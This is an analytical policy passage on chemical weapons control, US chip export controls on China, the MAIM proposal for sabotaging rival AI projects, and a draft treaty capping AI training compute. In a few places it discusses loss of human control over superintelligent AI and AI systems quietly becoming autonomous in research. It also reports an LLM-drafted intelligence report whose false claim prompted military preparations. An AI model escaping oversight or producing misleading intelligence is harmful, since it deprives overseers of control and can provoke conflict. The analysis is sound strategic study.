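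In Ukraine, Russian troops have used chemicals far more often, mostly a tear gas called CS. Drones drop it into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where they are easier to kill. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services confirmed that Russia was also using chloropicrin, a stronger agent that can be fatal in enclosed spaces (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*, 2025). The Dutch defence minister called the practice "more normalized, standardized, and widespread" (Reuters, *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says*, 2025).

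The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that someone had used CS tear gas in Ukraine but did not say who. In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, carried out with the organisation's help, became the first to link an attack to Russian forces. Ukraine counts about 14,000 such incidents during the war, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical attention (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). Russia's envoy claims the investigation rests on a fabricated Telegram post (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). More than 30 countries have called on Russia to stop (Fenbert, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, 2026), but the convention gives them no way to force it to.

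Russia's conduct is consistent with both a taboo against chemical weapons and the argument that they have little military value. Its government denies using them, as one would expect if there were a taboo, and its troops have not used nerve agents on the battlefield. But its troops use tear gas where it helps them, and nerve agents might gain them little against soldiers with masks while provoking a stronger Western response.

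### How much members gave up

The ban is good evidence that inspectors can monitor a dual-use industry across most of the world, but much weaker evidence that states will give up a weapon they consider vital. The United States and Russia, which destroyed the largest stockpiles, kept thousands of nuclear weapons. Some of the states with more reason to want chemical weapons stayed out. Egypt has long refused to join while Israel remains outside the NPT, and North Korea probably has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Syria joined only under threat and then violated the ban.

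But American leaders had once seen value in chemical weapons. When the US government called its stockpile "obsolete" in a 2023 editorial from its broadcaster VOA, many of the weapons were more than 50 years old. In 1987, after an 18-year pause, the United States had started making new nerve-agent shells to deter a Soviet gas attack. It stopped in 1990, when the two superpowers agreed to end production and destroy most of their stocks.

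Each superpower valued gas largely because the other had it. The rL term in the earlier inequality represents this part of the value, and an agreement that bound both sides reduced r. The convention was not the only cause of that reduction, because relations had improved before it existed. L was also bearable, since either side could have answered a secret gas attack with nuclear weapons.

South Korea's decision to give up its chemical weapons is harder to explain by their low value alone. It reportedly finished destroying them in 2008, although North Korea, its most likely enemy, was keeping a large stock. American protection presumably made the decision easier.

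## American controls on chip exports to China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from getting the chips needed for the most advanced AI, while American companies buy as many as they can. These controls are one-sided, unlike the chemical weapons ban, in which every country that joined accepted the same rules. They are the only attempt so far to deny a major power the means to develop advanced AI. Kennedy had no trade with China to cut off in the early 1960s, but by 2022 China's AI companies depended heavily on American chips.

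Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In terms of the earlier inequality, the controls raise C, the cost of China's programme, and lower p, its chance of success. They could slow China's work, but they gave its leaders little reason to change their aims because the Biden administration did not offer to lift them if China gave up some kinds of AI.

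### Where the chips come from

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips used for advanced AI. Part of its advantage is CUDA, the software programmers have used since 2007 to write programs for Nvidia chips. Switching to another maker's chips means redoing much of that work. Even so, design is the easiest stage of chipmaking for China to replace. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, already designs its own AI chips, called Ascend.

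Nvidia has no factories and pays TSMC, in Taiwan, to make its chips. A chip's power depends largely on how many transistors (tiny switches) fit on it, and TSMC can make them smaller and with fewer faults than almost anyone else. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, is several years behind.

TSMC prints its finest patterns on silicon with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. No other company sells such a machine, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC has to use older machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and expose the same layer several times to get finer lines. It made a processor for a Huawei phone this way in 2023, but the method is slower and ruins more chips.

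An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

Several of these firms are outside the United States. American officials reach them through the foreign direct product rule, which lets them control goods made abroad with American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so TSMC has to comply. The United States has relied more on persuasion for ASML, and in early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of some of their machines.

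### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence, which they could rarely get, to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. BIS also restricted sales of chipmaking machines and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

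Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed just inside the limits. Its H800 had the processing power of the banned H100 but slower connections between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came out in December 2024 and performed close to the best American models.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test based on the speed of links between chips, which ended sales of the H800. It also began requiring licences for shipments to more than 40 other countries, to make resale to China harder. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory, so it was poor at training models but good at running finished ones. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its blacklist.

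| Nvidia chip | Processing power (H100 = 1) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1 | 3.4 | Barred in October 2022 |
| H800 | 1 | 3.4 | Barred in October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | Barred in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | 1 | 4.8 | Possible with a licence since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.3 | 8.0 | Never allowed |

### The reversals of 2025 and the H200

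In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with different terms for different groups of countries. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

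The new administration tightened the controls on China and then loosened them. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, with the government taking 25 percent. On the same day American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of illegally exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

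In May 2026 the United States cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (Froman, *Beyond Taiwan, a 'Decent Peace' at the Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, no H200s had reportedly reached China by then, this time because the Chinese government was restricting purchases. The first deliveries came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was thought to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

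According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese import approval.

The Chinese government was weighing its companies' present needs against future independence. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee writes that China's leading AI companies want Nvidia's H200 for work that Chinese chips cannot yet do, while security hawks will accept American chips only as a stopgap. Aidan Powers-Riggs adds that buying H200s would deepen China's reliance on Taiwan, which makes the chips and which China claims as its territory, and that Chinese leaders may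 find this harder to accept than relying on Nvidia.

### Rented chips and the MATCH Act

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in foreign data centres. The United States moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides the computing power of more than about 760 Nvidia H200s to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. In its announcement, BIS (2026) called the chips "super intelligence" technology.

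Congress was already under pressure to do more when a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The text contains three measures on chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The main bill that congressional leaders had agreed to include, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

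Another proposal, the MATCH Act, would press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines. Its supporters want to stop ASML and its Japanese competitors from selling China machines that American firms may not sell. The bill matters to ASML because China provided more than a third of its sales in 2024. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

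This quarrel is real, although Chinese state media have an obvious interest in publicising it. The United States can't fully control lithography exports without the Netherlands, and if it forces its ally to comply, it could lose the willing cooperation it has had since 2023.

### China's hold on rare earths

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and many industrial machines. It mines about 70 percent of the world's supply and refines about 90 percent. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Within weeks, some foreign car plants halted production because they could not get magnets.

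On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, to stop firms such as Huawei from buying through subsidiaries. China called this "extremely egregious" and retaliated with much broader controls on rare earths, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*. These controls covered products containing even traces of certain rare earths, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) explains. They applied to some goods made outside China, much as American controls apply to chips made in Taiwan.

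Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China suspended its October controls. Both have since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China did not announce a pause for the licences it introduced in April 2025. The law firm Pillsbury warned that China could bring back the suspended controls because their legal framework is still in place.

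This is deterrence by punishment aimed at the United States. It seems to have had some effect, both on chips and on other issues. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration shelved plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, partly because officials feared for the trade deal. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thinks it is wrong to assume that the United States can quickly end its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

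But the threat has not stopped every new control. The rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the two leaders still spoke warmly of each other (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Carrying out the threat would also hurt Chinese exporters and give other countries a stronger reason to open their own mines and refineries.

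### How much China has been slowed

If the controls work, they should first reduce China's computing power. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that, among the large AI computing clusters Epoch could identify, the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity and China about 15 percent. Those clusters made up only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, so the true shares are uncertain. The Chinese figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

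Chinese factories have not made up the shortage. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, joined two processors to reach about four-fifths of an H100's processing power on paper. Many of the 910C's processors came from TSMC. The analyst Gregory Allen estimated that companies acting for Huawei had obtained more than two million of them in breach of the controls. Chris McGuire, a former American official who supports the controls, projected in December 2025 that Huawei's output would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster and Nvidia could make many more.

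Chip smuggling is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, so it could check very few buyers there.

Rented chips may matter more than smuggled ones. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and cites an export lawyer who says this training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. Chinese customers would account for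 only part of this loss, because the rule also restricts other sales to five countries. But even a quarter of the loss would exceed what Nvidia was earning from licensed sales to China at their autumn rate.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In May, CSIS also estimated the American lead to be a matter of months. One reason the gap is narrow is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Three major American developers have reported that others distilled their models without permission.

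The controls may have had a larger effect than a lead of a few months suggests. The lead could have been smaller without them, and it measures only the quality of the best model. A country with less computing power can run fewer copies of a model and try fewer research ideas, even if its best model is nearly as good. As AI does more of the work of AI research, that shortage could matter more.

### Whether the controls bought time or hastened self-sufficiency

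Some of the best evidence that the controls delayed China's progress comes from the people they were meant to hinder. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC still has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

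Critics such as Huang reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy Huawei chips when they could get better chips and software from Nvidia. Their orders now help pay for Huawei's next design. The Chinese government has also turned away chips it could have had. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, says the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

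China wanted independence in chips before the controls began. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2015 it adopted a target of making 70 percent of its key components and materials domestically by 2025. The controls probably changed Chinese companies' behaviour more than the government's goals, because they made American supply unreliable and so gave private buyers a reason to follow state policy. The American reversals of 2025 had a similar effect, since a company that planned around the H20 could suddenly lose its supply.

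Both accounts can be right, because the controls may slow China now but make it harder to slow later. Which effect matters more depends on when the decisive advances in AI come. If they come within a few years, a chip shortage could matter more than a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If they take much longer, the United States may have used up its leverage too early.

In neither account did the controls change China's mind about developing AI. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it has not dropped that goal. When the Trump administration loosened the controls, it sought revenue and access to rare earths in return, so China has had little chance to show whether it would accept limits on AI in exchange for chips.

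China's refusal of the H200s suggests that it does not see building superintelligence as especially urgent. A government that expected superintelligence soon, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the others, would have a strong reason to accept 600,000 powerful chips waiting in Hong Kong. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China is not yet bent on racing to superintelligence. The controls have therefore not been tested against an all-out Chinese effort, in which the government might take every chip it could get and concentrate them in one project.

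### CoCom and Soviet computers

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom had no founding treaty and decided by consensus, so an ally could block an American proposal. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent such vetoes. Companies also broke CoCom's rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the sales became public only in 1987.

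Advanced computers were high on CoCom's embargo list. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, partly to use IBM's software, but the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had released the System/360's successor. Soviet agents stole or smuggled in later Western machines, but by the 1980s the country was many years behind, especially in microchips and personal computers. The embargo was only one cause of this lag, because Soviet factories made unreliable parts and the policy of copying kept the country at least one generation behind. Chinese companies compete with one another and sell to the world, so an embargo alone would probably hold them back less. Even the Soviet Union, despite its shortages, found enough good components for its missiles by giving the military first claim on them.

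## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

Export controls can slow a rival's AI project, but a country that already has enough chips can carry on. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by three Americans, proposed a harsher form of denial. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and that each would hold back from its own bid because it expected to be sabotaged. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

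### Why AI dominance would threaten other states

The argument starts from the premise that a state which alone had AI better than any human scientist could develop new weapons faster than others could copy them. These might include missile defences and cyberweapons that left its rivals unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that an American promise to use such AI peacefully would not reassure Russia. In terms of the earlier inequality, they think L is enormous and assurance is unavailable.

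According to "Superintelligence Strategy", the decisive lead is likely to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A country a few months ahead could then pull away, because its research would speed up while its rival's did not. Humans might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would give even the leading country's allies a reason to object.

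In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop the ones that survived. Nobody could test such an operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs. If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed states have much less reason to sabotage one another's AI projects. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that fear of such an attack could provoke a preventive strike even if the attack is technically impossible.

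### The ladder of sabotage

Under MAIM, a state would begin with espionage. If it found a threatening project, it could try covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort strikes on data centres. The threat of these attacks could persuade governments to police their own projects, so the state might not have to carry them out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects.

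Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggested ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. Rivals would state in advance how they would respond to particular acts, and keep discussing the limits. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians. They would also avoid protecting their projects too heavily, since a rival might think they were preparing to rush to superintelligence. A minimal version of this arrangement needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would lead to agreed inspections.

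### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Each threatened to retaliate for an attack that would be hard to mistake, and the threat succeeded if it was never carried out. A state applying MAIM would sabotage an unfinished project before suffering any harm, because of what it expected the project to produce.

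MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They also hold MAIM to a lower standard than nuclear deterrence because it has to work only for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

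The comparison with Iran isn't very encouraging. Air strikes have delayed its nuclear programme without clearly ending it, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China had none either before its 1964 test, and the United States still decided to let the test go ahead.

### What a state could observe

MAIM requires each side to notice when the other is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side can do this reliably. Spies can count chips and data centres, Arnold writes, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials partly because it needed much less computing infrastructure than comparable American models.

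A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to report it. At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, some at several sites, so there are many places to watch. Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. A state might spread false information to look further behind than it is. Spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from spying to steal its work, so monitoring could increase tension.

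Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack without a doctrine of sabotage. But a government that has prepared its sabotage and announced that it will use it can act on a mistake much faster.

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Perry World House volume that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities. She would shorten it through faster and more open development. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous because developers in a hurry are tempted to neglect safety. If Kreps is right, MAIM would prolong the most dangerous time even if it succeeded, because it would work by keeping states in that ambiguous period for years.

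### An example: strike or wait

A state might learn that a rival is stockpiling advanced chips and that some of its best researchers have stopped publishing. The rival may have begun a recursion, using AI to build better AI, or it may be building a national cloud computing service. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such cases, the breakthrough is real in 50. The state can treat weak evidence as an alarm or wait for strong evidence. Inspections would give it better evidence to begin with.

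| Basis for an alarm | Real breakthroughs noticed | Real breakthroughs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak evidence | 45 | 5 | 190 | 19% |
| Strong evidence | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| Inspections | 45 | 5 | 19 | 70% |

A state that acts on weak evidence misses few breakthroughs, but four out of five alarms are false because harmless situations are much more common than breakthroughs. If it waits for strong evidence, it avoids most false alarms but misses half the breakthroughs. It needs better information to reduce both kinds of error at once.

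Whether a state should strike on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence depends on L, the loss it expects if its rival succeeds. Suppose a strike does the state 100 units of harm, mostly through the risk of war, and stops a real breakthrough half the time. A state that puts L at 500 does best to strike only on strong evidence. If it puts L at 3,000, it does better to strike on weak evidence, even though it would hit 190 harmless projects and stop only 22 or 23 dangerous ones. A government that believes the boldest claims about superintelligence will therefore strike on the weakest evidence. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell what AGI could do for its military power, though he notes that AI companies have a much louder voice and reasons to oversell it.

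The example leaves out the option of waiting for more information. Waiting is often sensible, but it is risky if the other side may strike first. Arnold describes how this risk could escalate. Each government fears that its rival sees it as close to superintelligence and is about to attack, so each has a reason to attack sooner.

False alarms can lead to military preparations. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship, according to a CNN report described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The title may overstate the danger, since intercepting one ship would not necessarily have started a war. But a secret advance in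 software would be much harder to check than physical cargo on a known ship.

### Where the red line lies

Some critics say MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a stated limit that would trigger sabotage if a rival crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the intelligence recursion is that red line. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years under most projections, and that states could agree on earlier limits if it proved faster.

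They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Mueller also sees some value in vagueness, because an opponent can safely go up to a precise limit.

But a blackout is public, while a recursion would happen inside a company and might begin gradually. AI systems could take over one research task after another, and even the government responsible might not know when they had become autonomous. Vague limits also seem to be weak, since Iran respected Netanyahu's specific limit of 2012 but later crossed many vaguer ones. Hendrycks and Khoja would deal with misunderstandings through continuing talks and, if those failed, through minor sabotage as a warning.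 But a rival might not recognise the warning if the sabotage looked like an ordinary malfunction.

### Dispersed and protected projects

A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its project, spread it over many sites or defend it heavily. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be difficult for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the data centres that house it are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax, and the supply chains for chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would be slow and expensive, and would hold back the developer's own research.

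This argument is strongest for a very large model trained at one site. It is weaker if better algorithms reduce the compute needed, or if the dangerous work consists of many smaller experiments. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so an attack on a Chinese project might have to hit a data centre in a third country.

MAIM requires governments to accept some vulnerability to sabotage, but they have good reasons to reduce it, because the defences that stop foreign saboteurs also stop thieves and terrorists. Mueller adds that American AI belongs to several private companies and that much of it is duplicated, so the government would find it hard to make the whole industry vulnerable even if it wanted to reassure China that way.

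*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that improved surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks unworkable. Deterrence would then rest on missile threats alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

### Whether sabotage would only delay

In a RAND commentary published days after the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. They wrote that giving up a project would impose "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". Since a state would lose its project either way, it might as well try to complete it.

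The earlier inequality shows how effective sabotage would have to be to deter a state. In the case with a dangerous rival, B and L are both 100, r is 0.5, the programme costs 20, and its chance of success is 0.6. If sabotage is the only penalty, the state goes ahead unless sabotage cuts that chance to about 0.13, which means stopping almost four in five projects that would otherwise have succeeded. If the rival faces equally effective sabotage and is therefore less of a danger, stopping about seven in ten is enough. A single sabotage attempt with a 50% chance of success would not deter the state in either case, though repeated attempts might.

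Sabotage may stop a project only temporarily. Attackers can destroy chips, but developers can keep copies of a trained model elsewhere, and their researchers still know how they made it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and it might choose slower methods that its rivals found less alarming. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This argument that MAIM could slow states down is more convincing than the claim that it would keep them from starting.

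### Escalation between nuclear powers

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they consider the coercive act. They expect more governments to accept this as they come to understand the stakes. In their view, superintelligence will create strong incentives for conflict anyway, and an agreed ladder of responses gives states options short of war.

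Their case for a ladder is reasonable, but the rungs differ in usefulness as well as danger. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry, but that small or deniable attacks are much harder to deter. Small attacks are also likely to achieve less, so the sabotage least likely to start a war may be too weak to stop a project. An attack large enough to stop it carries the greatest risk of retaliation.

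A state that is losing the race may also care little about retaliation in kind for its sabotage. Mueller compares the trade to giving up a rook to take an opponent's queen. To deter the sabotage, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than damage to its rival's AI industry, and the rival might not believe the threat.

Researchers disagree about how likely preventive attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang near one extreme and a group led by Zachary Burdette of RAND near the other. Mueller notes that China may not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster than the Americans do. In that case, bombing American data centres would destroy the work China hoped to learn from.

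### Reassurance and resilience

If a state would attack because it fears an AI-armed rival, the rival could try to reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival, using signalling games, which are mathematical models of how one side can convince another of its intentions.

The United States could try to reassure its rivals by publicly promising not to crush them, with serious penalties if it broke the promise. But a state with aggressive intentions could make the same promise, wait until it had superintelligence, and then break it. The promise is believable only if the penalties outweigh what even an aggressive government could gain by breaking it, and the gains from AI dominance might be so large that no ordinary penalty would be enough. The government making the promise may also change, through an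 election or because power alters what its leaders want. Guarantees that physically prevent the United States from crushing its rivals would be more convincing, but many of these depend on technology that does not exist.

These problems are less severe if other governments are uncertain about the danger. To fear disaster, a rival has to believe that AI can give lasting dominance, that the United States will achieve it, and that it would then use its power to destroy others. If Chinese leaders put the chance of each at one in two, given the ones before it, they would see a one in eight chance of disaster. American restraint would only need to keep that estimate below the level at which attacking looked better than waiting.

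Other researchers want to make attacks less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Both proposals conflict with MAIM, in which vulnerability reassures the rival. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot make itself as hard to attack as possible and also stay exposed enough to calm its rivals.

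### Whether any government has adopted the idea

No government had publicly adopted MAIM by early December 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, describes the lack of a clear AI deterrence posture as a significant gap in American strategy. It recommends threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that steal American models or attack American AI infrastructure, which would deter the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

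Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone had announced it. Intelligence services and cyber commands may well have prepared such attacks in secret. But secret preparations cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about them, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If these companies expected foreign governments to sabotage their projects, they would probably have better security than the lax security the proposal relies on.

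The idea has moved closer to official debate in Washington. On 27 August 2026 the think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures against a Chinese AGI project, including preventive strikes on the data centres that would train and run the AGI. He called such strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* on the French site Developpez.com.

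Stokes said at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start identifying what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The Chinese-language site 华侨网 reports this in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. It also reports the arms analyst William Hartung's response that attacking data centres over how China might one day use them would be extremely reckless. Stokes acknowledged that for decades the American government and its intelligence agencies had not been set up to obtain technological secrets by espionage, an ability they would need long before they could decide whether to strike.

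## A proposed treaty against superintelligence and the US-China talks of 2026

The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence was one sentence long and did not explain how a ban would work. The next month, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would add inspections to the spying that states would rely on under MAIM to monitor their rivals.

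### What the treaty would limit

The treaty's main limit would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer. DeepSeek's V3 model took about three times as many, so the limit is below what leading companies had already used.

A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The developer would have to disclose all its code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the main limit, and many were freely available for download. The treaty would let their owners keep using them but would limit further training to 10²³ operations.

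Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their figures as guesses and deliberately set them low. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical staff could change them immediately for up to 30 days.

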